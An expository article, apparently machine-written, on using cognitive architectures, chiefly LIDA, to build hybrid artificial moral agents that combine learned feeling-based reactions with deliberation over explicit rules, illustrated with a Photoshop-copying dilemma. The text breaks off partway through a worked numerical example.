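# Cognitive architectures as platforms for hybrid artificial moral agents

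## Cognitive architectures and the idea of a hybrid moral agent

A cognitive architecture is a general, reusable design for a mind. It specifies the mind's memories, ways of learning and method of selecting actions, and a programmer adds the knowledge a particular task needs. An artificial moral agent is a program or robot built to take moral considerations into account when it chooses an action. From about 2008, several research groups tried to build artificial moral agents from cognitive architectures. They wanted one mechanism to support both fast learned reactions and slower reasoning about rules, and to handle the agent's non-moral decisions as well. The best-known design uses LIDA, a model that Stan Franklin's group at the University of Memphis developed from a psychological theory of attention and consciousness. Other groups used CLARION, Soar, ACT-R, ICARUS, DIARC and ARCADIA.

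*An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) describes cognitive architectures as the computational infrastructure that supports cognitive models and AI agents. Unlike a chess program, which stores positions and scores moves in ways that are useful only for chess, a cognitive architecture contains no task until someone supplies one. An ordinary computer also has memory, control, input and output, but according to *A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research* (2016), it supplies only a fixed model for general computation. A cognitive architecture adds commitments about what a mind stores and how it arrives at its next step.

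Soar uses if-then rules to search a space of possible states, and it compiles the results of its problem solving into new rules. ACT-R also uses if-then rules, but numerical activations determine which memories it retrieves and how quickly. CLARION has one store of implicit knowledge, which neural networks learn, and another of explicit rules. None of the three is specific to ethics. *Toward an Integrated Cognitive–Ergonomic Architecture for Human–Machine Interaction* (2026) reviews Soar, ACT-R and LIDA as ways of modelling how people weld.

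Researchers build cognitive architectures for different purposes. Laird contrasts ACT-R, whose main purpose is to model human behaviour, with Soar, whose main purpose is to produce capable general agents. *Cybonto* (2021), a paper on cybersecurity, groups CLARION with ACT-R, and LIDA and ICARUS with Soar. The distinction is not firm, since the 40-year review counts ACT-R, along with Soar and LIDA, among the few architectures that explicitly aim at general intelligence. It still affects what would count as success, because a model of human moral judgment fails if people judge differently, whereas a moral agent might do better by departing from what people usually do.

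### Top-down and bottom-up

*Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots* (Wallach, 2007) traces the phrase "artificial moral agents" to a paper that the philosopher Colin Allen wrote with Gary Varner and Jason Zinser in 2000. Calling a system an artificial moral agent does not imply that it is conscious or has free will. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) postpone those questions and ask only how to get artificial agents to act as if they were moral agents. One of their examples is a driverless train whose computer has the information that five railway workers are on one track and a child is on the other. They point out that existing trains would do nothing with this information.

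When a machine has few options and a closed environment, its designers can work out the acceptable response to each situation in advance. In the interview *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, Allen (2010) calls this operational morality. In more open environments, the machine itself has to detect the morally relevant features of a situation and choose accordingly, which he calls functional morality. Researchers have pursued this harder goal from two directions.

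In the top-down approach, a programmer starts with a stated ethical theory or set of rules and writes an agent that applies it. Examples include the Ten Commandments, Kant's categorical imperative (act only on principles that you could will everyone to follow), utilitarianism, and Isaac Asimov's fictional three laws of robotics. This approach is attractive because people can inspect the agent's commitments and use its rules to explain its decisions.

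Rules conflict, however. Asimov ranked his laws so that protecting humans came before obeying them, and obeying them before self-preservation, but many of his stories are still about conflicts between the laws. The ranking does not help, for instance, when two people give a robot incompatible orders. Wallach cites Roger Clarke, who concluded from the stories that an engineer might well decide rules are not an effective way to design a robot that must behave morally. A single master principle, such as "produce the best consequences", avoids conflict between rules but requires knowledge nobody has, because the consequences of an action have no natural end. Allen calls this a "computational black hole", in which the agent cannot gather and process all the information it needs. Theories that do not count consequences fare somewhat better, though an agent still needs to know a good deal about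 human psychology and the effects of its actions to tell whether a duty applies. These problems are smaller for an agent that works in one narrow field than for one that moves between fields. Wallach suggests that four duties from medical ethics might suffice for a medical system, and researchers had already built an assistant that gives advice on informed consent.

In the bottom-up approach, moral behaviour arises from learning, development or evolution rather than from a programmed ethical theory. Peter Danielson and others, for example, simulated evolution among artificial creatures to see whether social values would emerge. A designer may still use an ethical theory to specify what the agent should achieve, but the theory does not determine how the agent works. Learned behaviour adapts to new situations on limited information, where rules do badly.

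What the agent learns may not match any standard we would endorse. Wallach notes that it is unclear what goal an evolving moral agent should have, or how to define one that a self-organising system could use. He adds that learning and evolution are slow even on fast computers. Allen, Wallach and Smit point out that moral upbringing is unreliable in human children, and question whether it would be reliable in machines. Allen says that once a learning system becomes complex, it is often unclear why it produced a given outcome. Anyone checking the system against a standard can then judge it only by its behaviour.

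### The hybrid proposal

Allen was a philosopher of mind and science, not an ethicist, when an artificial intelligence journal invited him to write an article. He began by asking whether theories such as Kant's or Bentham's could be computed. The difficulties he and his co-authors met led them to look for an alternative to programming a better theory. In *Artificial Morality* (2005), Allen, Smit and Wallach compared top-down, bottom-up and hybrid strategies and the criteria of success suited to each. According to *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024), they held that rule-based methods cannot offer a complete solution because such methods cope poorly with real-world tasks, and that a hybrid should combine the strengths of the top-down and bottom-up approaches.

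*Merging Top‐Down and Bottom‐Up* (2009), a chapter of Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines*, uses Aristotle's ethics as a model. It treats virtues as already hybrid, since one can describe honesty explicitly but a person seems to acquire it from the bottom up. Allen sketches a machine version in which training gives a reactive layer basically sound responses. The same system then monitors the results of its actions and evaluates them against principles. If it learns that it has harmed someone, it should retrain its reactions or revise its principles. Allen thought this was a very hard problem, perhaps the point at which the project "slides down the slope into science fiction".

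In a hybrid agent, learned reactions and explicit rules both influence the choice. In 2010, Wallach, Franklin and Allen stated in *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making* that such systems must also specify how the bottom-up and top-down processes interact. This matters because robots with the same rule and the same training can be morally quite different agents, depending on how the two are combined. Allen mentions the rule "never borrow a tool without asking", which a good agent should sometimes break. Suppose a robot needs a stranger's crowbar to free someone from a car. If the rule can veto any action, the robot leaves the person in the car. If the rule only enters into a review afterwards, the robot takes the crowbar, but it will also take tools when nobody is trapped, until the reviews have changed its habits. If rule and reaction each add some weight to the decision,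 the robot's choice depends on those weights.

Allen makes the same point when he compares his idea with the work of the roboticist Ronald Arkin. Arkin's design for military robots includes an "ethical governor", which operates immediately before an action, and an "ethical adaptor", which updates the robot's constraints after a violation. Allen finds the adaptor closer to his own idea. But Arkin treats the rules themselves, such as the Geneva Conventions, as known and fixed, while Allen wants an agent that can reinterpret them.

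Not everyone uses "hybrid" in this way. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) attributes to Wallach, Allen and Smit a narrower sense, in which a hybrid agent starts with rules or values and modifies them into a system for telling right from wrong. It contrasts this with the engineer's sense, a combination of symbolic and statistical methods. A system that used a neural network to recognise objects but took all its ethics from a fixed list would be hybrid only in the engineer's sense. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, still sort the field into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid work, but they concede that whether a system counts as bottom-up or hybrid depends partly on who is classifying it.

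### Why a general architecture looked like the right place

Wallach and colleagues' central claim is that an agent can make many moral decisions with the same mechanisms it uses for decisions in general, so designers don't need to build a special mechanism for moral cases. People do not seem to have a dedicated moral faculty. They notice things, feel something about them, remember similar cases, imagine what might happen and sometimes stop to think. The designer of an architecture that aims to model all of this already has to specify how a quick response gives way to deliberation, and how the result of deliberation changes the next quick response. A design that works for choosing a route or answering a question might also work for keeping a promise.

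This turned a vague requirement into engineering questions. Wallach and colleagues ask where an agent's learned values are stored and how experience strengthens or weakens them. They ask how the agent represents a rule, what brings the rule to its attention, and how a rule might become an unconscious rule of thumb. They also ask what moves the agent from reacting to deliberating, what ends the deliberation, how the agent could try out a plan in imagination, and how it could learn from checking the result. Most of these questions do not obviously arise for a program written to apply one ethical theory.

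The three authors chose LIDA mainly because one of them, Franklin, had built it. They hesitate to call it more general or more powerful than Soar, ACT-R or CLARION, though they expect it to prove a more detailed and faithful model of human cognition. They also allow that some moral decisions may need additional mechanisms, which they leave for others to work out. Critics who prefer a separate ethical module can build on this sizeable concession. No architecture settles which rules the agent should have, even if it lets any rule influence any reaction.

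### Fast and slow moral judgment

The pairing of quick reactions with slow reasoning has a counterpart in psychology. The dual-process view of moral judgment, which Joshua Greene and colleagues proposed in the early 2000s, holds that people reach moral verdicts by a fast, emotional process or by a slow, deliberate one. On their account, the fast process leads people to reject doing harm whatever the benefit, and the slow process leads them to judge that a harm is worth its benefits. In their experiments, people who approved of inflicting harm in person, such as pushing a man in front of a trolley to save five others, took longer to answer than people who rejected it.

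Psychologists dispute this two-process account. Christensen and Gomila (2026), in *Rethinking Moral Judgment*, report results from a revised set of dilemmas that controlled for factors the original set had not, such as whether the harm was intended and whether it was avoidable. Participants rated each action from 1 ("I don't do it") to 7 ("I do it"). They answered quickly at both ends of the scale and slowly in the middle, whether or not the harm was personal. Christensen and Gomila conclude that a slow answer indicates conflict between the options and need not indicate reasoning about consequences. Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, replaces the two processes with three: a system that searches through the likely outcomes of each action, a habitual system that relies on how similar actions have turned out before, and a reflex to avoid anything unpleasant. Each assigns values to the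 available actions, and the sum of the values sets the probability of choosing each one. Crockett also suggests that the outcome-searching system can retrain the habitual one by simulating cases. This model is more useful to builders of hybrid agents than the two-process account because it proposes a specific way for the systems to combine.

The architecture designs need only assume that some moral responses come quickly from learned dispositions while others take deliberation, and nothing in Christensen and Gomila's data contradicts that. In Greene's theory, the verdict that looks like obedience to a rule is the fast one, whereas a typical hybrid agent handles explicit rules on its slow side, so evidence for his theory would give the designs little direct support. Wallach and colleagues took their own division from Aaron Sloman, who works on the design of minds. It has a further level beyond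 reflex and deliberation, at which people periodically re-examine the criteria by which they decide.

### Described, built, tested

Publications on these agents report work at very different stages, and the stage is not always obvious from the prose. Wallach and colleagues describe LIDA's mechanisms mostly in the present tense, but they also state that only parts of the model have been implemented so far and that they have not yet designed how it would learn what to pay attention to. They call the model computational because they have designed each of its modules, and most of its processes, for implementation.

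Three grades of evidence help distinguish such cases. A design is *described* if it exists only as a specification in text, *built* if someone has run it as a program on at least one case, and *tested* if someone has compared its behaviour with human data or had users judge it.

The grades matter more for hybrid agents than for many other programs because the disputed part is the interaction, which depends on details that a description can leave vague. One can write that a rule "competes" with an impulse without specifying how, but a running program needs a number for the strength of each and some way for experience to change the numbers. Even then, a successful run on one dilemma may show only that the programmer found numbers that give the intended answer. Comparing the results with people's judgments, or with the reactions of people who have to deal with the agent, can show whether the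 same settings work in other cases. Wallach and colleagues acknowledged that it was impossible to determine whether a complete version of their own model, LIDA, would show enough moral acumen to count as a moral agent without building and testing it.

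## How LIDA perceives, attends and acts

LIDA takes its overall plan from global workspace theory, which the neuropsychologist Bernard Baars published in 1988. In this theory, a brain runs many specialised processes at once, most of them unconsciously. One process may recognise faces while another retrieves memories and another prepares a movement. Information from any of them may be useful to the others, but no central index records which ones could use it. Baars proposed that processes form temporary groups, called coalitions, around particular pieces of content, and that these coalitions compete for attention. The winner's content enters the "global workspace", which broadcasts it to all the other processes at once. If someone smells smoke while reading, the smell displaces the book from attention, and memories of the stove and ways of leaving the room become available together.

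In *The Timing of the Cognitive Cycle*, Madl, Baars and Franklin (2011) repeat Baars's comparison of the mind to a theatre. A spotlight picks out one bright spot on the stage, which is the only conscious part, and an audience of specialists watches from the dark. They also cite evidence that people can be conscious of only one content at a time. When two images flash in quick succession, for example, people are worst at identifying the second if it appears about 225 milliseconds after the first. This finding fits the theory, but it could also fit other theories of attention.

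Many researchers treat global workspace theory as an account of phenomenal consciousness, or what it is like to have an experience. In *A Case for AI Consciousness*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024) argue that if the theory is correct, language agents (programs that use a language model to choose actions) might easily be made phenomenally conscious, if they are not already. LIDA's designers make no such claim for their model. They use "conscious" to mean that something is in the broadcast and the rest of the system can use it.

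### One cognitive cycle

LIDA divides an agent's activity into cognitive cycles. In each cycle, the agent updates its picture of the situation, attends to part of it and selects an action. Franklin and Ramamurthy's *Motivations, Values and Emotions* illustrates the cycle with a teenage boy who steps out of a classroom and sees a bully named Paul coming down the hall.

The cycle starts in sensory memory, which holds input from outside and inside the agent for a few tens of milliseconds. Detectors there respond to simple features and pass activation to perceptual memory, a network of nodes and links. Nodes can represent objects, people, categories, actions or feelings, and links represent relations between them. Each node has a base-level activation, which measures how useful it has been in the past, and a current activation, which measures its relevance now. If the two together exceed a threshold,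 a copy of the node enters the workspace. In the boy's case, copies of the nodes for Paul, bully and fear all enter the workspace.

The workspace holds the agent's model of its current situation. It is separate from the global workspace, and its contents are not yet conscious. Whatever enters the workspace cues the agent's longer-term memories. Transient episodic memory keeps details of events for a few hours or a day, such as where one parked this morning, while declarative memory may hold facts and events for a lifetime. The sight of Paul brings back the boy's last encounter with him, including the pain. Meanwhile, small special-purpose processes called codelets add relations that the senses do not supply, such as a causal link between two events.

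The model soon contains more than the agent can deal with at once. Attention codelets search it, each for its own kind of content, and build coalitions from what they find. According to Franklin, Madl and colleagues, in *A LIDA Cognitive Model Tutorial*, a coalition's activation depends on four things:

- the activation of the material in it
- the base-level activation of the codelet that built it
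- how closely the material matches what that codelet searches for
- how recently a very strong coalition won, because such a win temporarily weakens the ones that follow

The coalition with the highest activation wins each contest. A contest begins when one coalition's activation passes a threshold, when the combined activation of all coalitions passes a separate threshold, when no new coalition has arrived for a while, or when too long has passed without a broadcast. An urgent event can therefore trigger a contest immediately, but something still reaches attention when little is happening.

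The broadcast goes to nearly every part of LIDA. Its main recipient is procedural memory, which stores templates for action called schemes. A scheme consists of a context, an action, an expected result and a base-level activation that estimates how likely the action is to produce the result in that context. When a scheme's context overlaps enough with the broadcast, LIDA copies the scheme and fills in the details of the present case. The boy's fear and his sight of the bully call up a scheme for stepping back into the classroom.

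These copies then compete in the action selection module. A copy starts with more activation if the broadcast was strong, its context matches well, the scheme has been reliable and its result is close to one of the agent's goals. It also gains activation from another copy if it could bring about the conditions that copy needs, and loses activation if it would destroy them. LIDA selects a single action, and sensory-motor memory turns it into specific movements, so the boy steps back into the classroom. At the same time, LIDA creates an expectation codelet, which checks whether the action has the expected result.

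Wallach and colleagues put the length of a cycle at roughly 300 milliseconds. Madl, Baars and Franklin used brain recordings and reaction-time experiments to estimate the length of each stage. They estimate that people recognise a stimulus within 80 to 100 milliseconds, that the broadcast begins 200 to 280 milliseconds after the stimulus appears, and that choosing an action takes another 60 to 110, for a total of 260 to 390 milliseconds. Cycles overlap, so a person can complete five to ten a second, but only one broadcast can happen at a time, and only one action can be selected at a time. Madl and colleagues call these durations working estimates. The experiments used very simple tasks, most of which required no recall, so a reaction that draws on memories of a person or an earlier incident might well take longer.

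### Feelings, valence and moral intuition

Feelings motivate every choice LIDA makes. It has no built-in drives and no separate table of values. Its designers use "feeling" for states such as thirst and pain, and reserve "emotion" for feelings with cognitive content, such as shame at something one has said. Each feeling is a node in perceptual memory whose valence is fixed as either positive or negative. Distress at running out of air and relief at the next breath are therefore separate nodes rather than opposite ends of one scale. A node's current activation gives the strength of the feeling. Several feelings can be active at once, such as fear and exhilaration on a roller coaster.

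Feelings affect the cycle at several points. In the workspace, a feeling node helps cue memories of earlier events. It also adds activation to any coalition that contains it, which makes that content more likely to win attention. If the feeling reaches the broadcast, it adds activation to every scheme that has the same feeling in its context. It can also change how the agent carries out the action, as when an angry person squeezes a soda can harder than usual.

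Valence affects the choice of action indirectly. Fear is negative, yet it makes stepping back into the classroom more likely. Wallach and colleagues write that a feeling can increase or decrease the value of an action, but the mechanism they describe for the moment of choice only adds activation. A negative feeling can work against an action at that moment by strengthening its rivals. Otherwise, it lowers the action's value later, through learning. According to the tutorial, if the feelings associated with a result are positive in total, the scheme that produced it gains base-level activation, and other schemes that could have led to the same result get a slight boost. If the total is negative, the scheme loses activation. An agent that felt shame after making a cruel joke would be less likely to make another because the scheme for making such jokes would have less activation in the next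 competition.

Wallach and colleagues locate a LIDA agent's bottom-up values, its counterpart to learned moral intuition, in the associations between feelings and particular people, objects, actions and situations. An association can form when a feeling and a perception occur in the same cycle, particularly if the feeling is strong. It soon fades unless the agent attends to it, and it strengthens each time the agent does so again. An agent could thus develop an aversion to cruelty without storing any statement that cruelty is wrong.

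The same process can produce prejudice. Wallach and colleagues point out that negative feelings may attach automatically to anyone outside the agent's own group. They describe LIDA as morally neutral, and say that a LIDA agent may well act on strongly reinforced impulses without considering what others need. How good its intuitions are depends on the feelings its designers gave it and on what it has experienced since.

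Franklin, Madl and colleagues (2014), in *LIDA*, prefer feelings to fixed instructions because a fear of one thing can transfer to something similar, and hunger leaves an agent free to learn many ways of satisfying it. With fixed instructions, a programmer would have to specify what to eat in each circumstance. They also describe how appraisal codelets could produce emotions. These codelets would examine whether an event matters to the agent, what it implies, whether the agent can cope with it, and how it compares with the agent's own standards and those of its group. They would then attach an emotion of suitable strength. The comparison with standards matters for a hybrid agent because an explicit norm, recalled from memory, could influence a quick emotional response before any deliberation.

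All of this existed only as a description in 2014, when Franklin and his co-authors stated that they had not yet implemented feelings in the software. McCall, Franklin and colleagues (2020) later presented a fuller motivation system built on the same idea. Wallach and colleagues raise the unresolved question of whether a symbol for a feeling, without any bodily component, would still "carry the full import of the feeling" when the agent chooses. They also concede that it may be simplistic to measure positive and negative feelings on a common scale, which the tutorial's learning rule needs because it adds the two together.

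### Learning from each broadcast

In global workspace theory, attention is sufficient for learning. LIDA can therefore learn at every broadcast, several times a second. It can strengthen an existing item by raising its base-level activation, which makes the agent readier to recognise or do something already in its repertoire. It can also create a new item, which extends the repertoire. LIDA creates new items on the slightest justification and lets most of them decay. An item survives if it comes to attention often enough for reinforcement to outpace decay.

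| Kind of learning | Strengthening an existing item | Creating a new item |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual: recognising things | Raises the base-level activation of nodes and links in the broadcast | Adds nodes and links for new objects, categories or relations |
| Episodic: remembering events | Reinforces the memory of an event that has come to attention again | Records a new event in transient episodic memory |
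| Procedural: knowing what to do | Raises a scheme's base-level activation (a bad result lowers it) | Builds a new scheme by changing the context or result of an old one, which remains in memory |
| Attentional: knowing what to notice | Raises the base-level activation of a codelet whose coalition has won | Would form new attention codelets from old ones |

Events reach declarative memory only later, when the agent is offline, and only if they have not decayed by then. According to the tutorial, this transfer happens in people during sleep. Stronger feelings make the agent learn more, up to a point, after which they interfere with learning.

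When LIDA's designers wrote the tutorial, they still had no way to create new attention codelets. This is a serious gap for a moral agent because LIDA learns only from what it broadcasts. An agent with no codelet sensitive to embarrassment, for example, might rarely attend to other people's embarrassment and so have little chance to learn that it matters.

### An illustration: noticing that someone is in pain

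Franklin and Ramamurthy's schoolboy is protecting himself. The same steps might also produce a response to someone else's trouble, as an example with invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose a robot running on LIDA is carrying a lunch tray along a hospital corridor. Ahead of it, a man picks up a bag, winces and grips his wrist.

Feature detectors respond to his face and a short cry. Activation spreads to the nodes for the man, the bag and pain in another person. Because of the robot's past experience, activation also spreads along a link to a node for distress, which has negative valence. Once in the workspace, these nodes cue the memory of a patient who grimaced in the same way yesterday and then dropped a cup. A codelet adds a causal link between lifting the bag and the pain.

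Two coalitions now compete. One contains the lunch that is due in a room down the corridor, and has an activation of 0.5. The other contains the man's pain, and has an activation of 0.7, which would be only 0.4 without the distress node. The man's pain wins, and LIDA broadcasts it. The broadcast matches the context of a scheme for stopping to offer help, and partly matches that of a scheme for steering around a person in the way. Only the helping scheme has distress in its context, so it gets the extra activation and wins. The robot stops and asks whether the man would like a hand with his bag, without having consulted a rule about helping people or weighed his pain against a late lunch.

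If the robot had linked other people's pain less strongly to distress, the lunch would have got its attention instead. The robot would then have passed the man without considering whether to help, and it would have learned nothing about pain from the encounter. Much of its moral character would thus lie in what gets its attention before it chooses an action.

The outcome then affects how the robot responds next time. If the man accepts with a smile and the robot has a positive feeling about it, the helping scheme gains activation. If he snaps that he can manage, the scheme loses activation, and after enough rebuffs the robot could learn to stop offering help. It might instead build a narrower scheme for offering help only to people who look as if they want it. That would be a better lesson, but the robot could learn it only if its perceptual memory already distinguished such people or could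 learn to.

Real use would require components that are assumed in the example. Wallach and colleagues expect that a moral agent will need attention codelets sensitive to the facial and vocal expressions of the people its actions affect, but they do not know whether these would differ in design from ordinary codelets. In a later paper, *Consciousness and Ethics*, Wallach, Allen and Franklin (2011) state that some moral decisions will require attributes of consciousness, such as the ability to empathise with others' suffering. A distress node that activates at the sight of a wince may be enough to make the robot stop, but it is unclear whether this is empathy.

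### Four speeds of response

LIDA's designers call the robot's offer of help a consciously mediated action. The information behind it was in the broadcast, but the selection was unconscious. Wallach and colleagues compare this with a driver who turns left at a familiar junction, conscious of the street but not thinking about the choice. Ordinary speech is similar, since people seldom plan their next sentence and are sometimes surprised by it. An agent can select such actions about five to ten times a second.

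Automatized actions are at least as fast. Each one triggers the next directly, without a broadcast in between. This is how drivers make small steering corrections on an empty road while thinking about something else. Practice turns consciously mediated actions into automatized ones, so a nurse who has learned to lower her voice at night may eventually do so without noticing.

Alarms are faster still, taking under 50 milliseconds according to Wallach and colleagues. If another car swerves in front, a driver may have braked and turned the wheel by the time he becomes aware of the danger. In their version, a learned pattern in perceptual memory activates procedural memory directly, skipping the workspace, the broadcast and the usual action selection. The later tutorial keeps the selection step but starts it immediately, and allows a brief stop in the workspace to collect details. Neither version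 fits easily with the estimate by Madl and colleagues that recognising an object takes 80 to 100 milliseconds. An alarm that fast would presumably have to respond to something cruder than a recognised object, such as sudden movement. It might make a robot swerve away from a child, but could hardly take account of who was at fault.

In volitional decision-making, the slowest kind, the agent consciously deliberates over many cycles, as when planning a route to the airport. This takes seconds or, in the words of Wallach and colleagues, "much, much longer". They think people make nearly all their choices, including moral ones, within a single cycle.

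Franklin and colleagues liken consciously mediated action to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's System 1 (fast thinking) and volitional decision-making to his System 2 (slow thinking), but they deny that the two are separate systems. Each step of a deliberation in LIDA is a consciously mediated action, such as adding something to the workspace, which LIDA selects in the ordinary way within one cycle. So when an agent reasons about a rule, its learned feelings and habits of attention still determine which considerations come to mind.

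## How LIDA would deliberate about a moral rule

LIDA's volitional decision-making is based on a theory that the psychologist William James set out in 1890 in "Will", a chapter of *The Principles of Psychology*. James held that the thought of an action is enough to cause it unless another thought interferes. In his example, someone talking after dinner finds that he has been eating nuts from the dish without deciding to. James called this ideo-motor action and regarded it as the normal form of voluntary behaviour.

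William James thought that getting out of bed on a freezing morning in a room without a fire contained his whole psychology of the will in miniature. People lie there thinking of the day's duties, but the thought of the warm bed and the cold air keeps them from acting on each resolution. In his experience, they seldom get up by an act of will. Their minds wander, they briefly forget the warmth and the cold, the idea of getting up returns unopposed, and they find that they have got up.

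For James, deliberation occurs when a person has ideas for and against an action in mind at the same time. He calls these ideas the reasons or motives for the decision. Deliberation may go on for weeks, and two motives unrelated to the merits of the case affect when it ends. One is impatience, since deciding relieves the tension of doubt, and the other is dread of doing something irrevocable. LIDA has a built-in counterpart to impatience but not to dread.

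Baars included James's theory in global workspace theory, and Wallach and colleagues describe how LIDA would implement it with three kinds of attention codelet. A proposer brings a possible action to attention, an objector brings a reason against it, and a supporter brings a reason for it. In their example, a thirsty person thinks of drinking orange juice, then thinks it is too sweet. He thinks of beer next, but it is too early in the day for that, and then he thinks that orange juice is more nutritious. No further objection comes to mind, so he drinks the juice.

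James might have disliked dividing deliberation among several characters. In the same chapter, he tells psychologists to give up the "fabulous warfare of separate agents called 'ideas'". He thought that a person deliberating has the whole conflict in mind at once, and that background reasons keep restraining the action even when attention is elsewhere. LIDA, by contrast, broadcasts one coalition at a time, and an objection affects the timing of the decision only when LIDA broadcasts it.

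### The timekeeper

If an action goes ahead when nothing opposes it, the agent needs some way to tell that no objection is coming. LIDA uses a timer for this. When a proposal wins the competition for attention, the broadcast calls up a general scheme for deliberating. The first step of that scheme writes the proposal into the workspace, creates a timekeeper codelet and starts the timer. After that, the timer responds to whatever the agent broadcasts next:

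- An objection stops the timer and resets it.
- A supporting reason, or a different proposal, starts it again from the beginning.
- If the timer runs out, a scheme for carrying out the current proposal enters action selection with very high activation. LIDA then selects it unless there is a crisis.

An agent can therefore act quickly on an unopposed proposal, but it has no corresponding step for deciding against a proposal. When an objection succeeds, the timer stays off and the agent turns to other things.

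Wallach and colleagues recognized that this process could loop without reaching a decision, and they describe three ways to make that less likely. A codelet loses activation each time its content is broadcast, so that content is less likely to be broadcast again. The timekeeper also allows slightly less time after each restart, which they call impatience. Finally, a supervising process could detect that deliberation has gone on long enough and pick an option, though nobody had implemented this. They do not report running the procedure on a moral case.

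The timer, the falling activation and the impatience came from IDA, an earlier program the group developed to find new postings for US Navy sailors. Franklin explains in *An Autonomous Software Agent for Navy Personnel Work* (2003) that IDA's codelets had different preferences. One might give most weight to low moving costs and propose the second job on the list, while another might prefer a job with a higher priority. If two codelets kept proposing the same two jobs, the falling activation and the impatience ended the exchange.

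That was a sensible way to choose a job offer because, before any codelet made a proposal, IDA had already searched the Navy's list using hard constraints and checked that the dates could work. The Navy could reasonably offer either job, so it did little harm if one preference gave way because it had come up too often. But a moral objection may be a reason to reject an option altogether. The LIDA design makes such objections compete with preferences, without an earlier search to remove forbidden options.

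### Copying Photoshop

In Wallach and colleagues' main example, an employee gets used to working with Photoshop, an expensive image editor her company has licensed, and feels an urge to copy it onto her home computer. It occurs to her that this would be illegal, and stealing. But she would use it for projects that benefit the company, though also for projects of her own. Still, most of the work would be for the company, and she continues to argue with herself.

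In LIDA, the urge corresponds to a proposer codelet that wins attention for the idea of copying the program. The timer starts, and the proposal enters the workspace, where it cues the agent's long-term memories. Because the agent has previously associated copying with stealing, the proposal retrieves the rule "thou shalt not steal" from semantic memory, a part of declarative memory. The rule enters the workspace as a structure of nodes and links, the same format as everything the agent perceives. An objector codelet then forms a coalition carrying the objection that copying Photoshop would be stealing. If that coalition wins attention, LIDA broadcasts it and the timer stops. A supporter codelet then restarts the timer with the idea that the work would benefit the company.

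In this design, the rule only stops the timer. For that to happen, the agent has to recall the rule, a codelet has to pick it up, and the resulting coalition has to win attention in time. A program with an ethical filter would test every action against its rules, but LIDA does not. Supporters can also use rules, such as a duty to meet a deadline, which might count in favour of copying the program.

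The first of these steps depends heavily on association. An agent that associated copying with making backups might never recall the rule against stealing. The design also has no step for working out whether this particular copy would be theft. Wallach and colleagues point out that some licences allow one user to install a program both at the office and at home, but the agent would consider this only if it also recalled the licence.

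James wrote that much of deliberation consists of trying out different ways to think of an act, and that doubt ends when we find one to which a settled principle applies. His drunkard never thinks of himself as being a drunkard. He tells himself that he is testing a new brand, that it would be a sin to waste what is already poured, or that it is Christmas Day. An employee who thinks of copying Photoshop as "working from home" is redescribing the act in the same way.

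A strong objection can also lead to better proposals. Wallach and colleagues expect that when a rule outlasts a weak proposal, the agent will have to look for one that satisfies the rule. For example, the employee might ask the company to pay for a second licence. For harder problems, they suggest that LIDA could build and compare imagined scenarios in its workspace. Their example is an architect who has to fit a house onto a wooded lot while saving as many trees as possible. She imagines floor plans and judges them by functional, aesthetic and moral criteria before anyone cuts down a tree. In their 2011 paper, they add that a finished scenario may cue an objection, and that the response may be as small as altering one part of the plan.

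This is an attractive picture of moral thinking because the objections help shape the plan as well as block it. But Wallach and colleagues acknowledge that LIDA may not be able to handle complex scenarios, a problem it shares with other AI methods. To judge whether a rule is itself a good one, an agent would also need to monitor and revise its own deliberation, and nobody had implemented this in LIDA.

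### How a rule becomes a habit

Most decisions don't involve deliberation. According to Wallach and colleagues, an agent usually deliberates because a situation seems new to it. If it has a learned response that fits, it uses that response within a single cycle. Otherwise, it keeps attending to the situation, and proposals and objections come to mind. *Cognitively inspired decision making for software agents* describes the same division in IDA between routine solutions and non-routine ones that need conscious deliberation.

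Repeated deliberation can turn a rule into one of these quick responses. If the agent applies the same rule in many similar situations, perceptual memory may acquire a node for that kind of case, such as "don't copy software without a license". Over time, the node gains links to other nodes, particularly to negative feelings. Eventually the agent perceives the rule as part of the situation, much as it perceives the computer on the desk. The node then inhibits the proposer codelets, so the idea of copying the program doesn't come up.

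The agent can also come to act on a permission automatically. If the licence allows a copy at home and the agent meets this situation often enough, it can learn a scheme for copying the software and select that scheme in one cycle. Wallach and colleagues add that the agent must have chosen the action through deliberation at least once before it can learn such a scheme.

This is the most hybrid part of the design. An explicit rule changes what the agent notices and feels, so that it later does the right thing without consulting the rule. People seem to learn much of their morality this way. For example, a parent repeatedly tells a child not to take other children's toys, hoping that the child will eventually stop wanting to.

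But an agent that no longer thinks of copying software also loses its usual occasion to reconsider the rule. If a new employer's licence permits home use, the agent may never find out unless it has learned to perceive the difference between licences. Novelty is also a poor guide to moral importance, since an office worker who has copied programs for years finds nothing new in copying another. The condition about prior deliberation gives only limited protection, because one bad decision can satisfy it.

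### Checking the outcome

LIDA creates an expectation codelet with each action it selects, and the codelet becomes strongly active if the result differs from what the agent predicted. The difference then comes to the agent's attention, and the agent becomes more or less likely to take that action in similar circumstances. Wallach and colleagues think moral development could work the same way, provided that the agent considered moral factors when it chose the action and predicted the moral outcome.

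That proviso matters in the Photoshop case. Suppose the employee copies the program, expecting it to run on her computer at home. It runs, and nobody at work notices. The result matches her prediction, so the expectation codelet detects no mismatch. If she is pleased with the program, LIDA's ordinary learning strengthens the scheme for copying. She would learn that she had done something wrong only if she had also predicted how the act would affect the software's makers, or how she would feel afterwards, and could check that prediction against what happened.

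An agent that decides against an action may learn even less, because the design does not mention an expectation codelet for that case. The employee who leaves Photoshop at the office would therefore get no comparable feedback on her decision.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Wallach and colleagues give no values for activation, weakening or the length of the timer. The calculation below uses invented numbers and is much simpler than LIDA would be, but it shows how the parts could interact.

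Suppose the timer runs for six cycles at first, four after the first restart and two after the second. A codelet loses a quarter of its activation each time its content is broadcast, and a codelet with activation below 0.4 can't reach attention. While the timer is off, the strongest remaining proposer or supporter restarts it. Weaker objections take longer to reach attention because other matters reach it first, so suppose also that an objection with activation *a* needs 2/*a* cycles, rounded up to a whole number. An objection at 0.9 needs three cycles.

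In the first run, the rule against stealing is strong (0.9) and the temptation is moderate (0.6). The second run swaps these values. The third run is the same as the first, except that the agent also has the excuse that the program would be for work, which acts as a supporter with an activation of 0.5.

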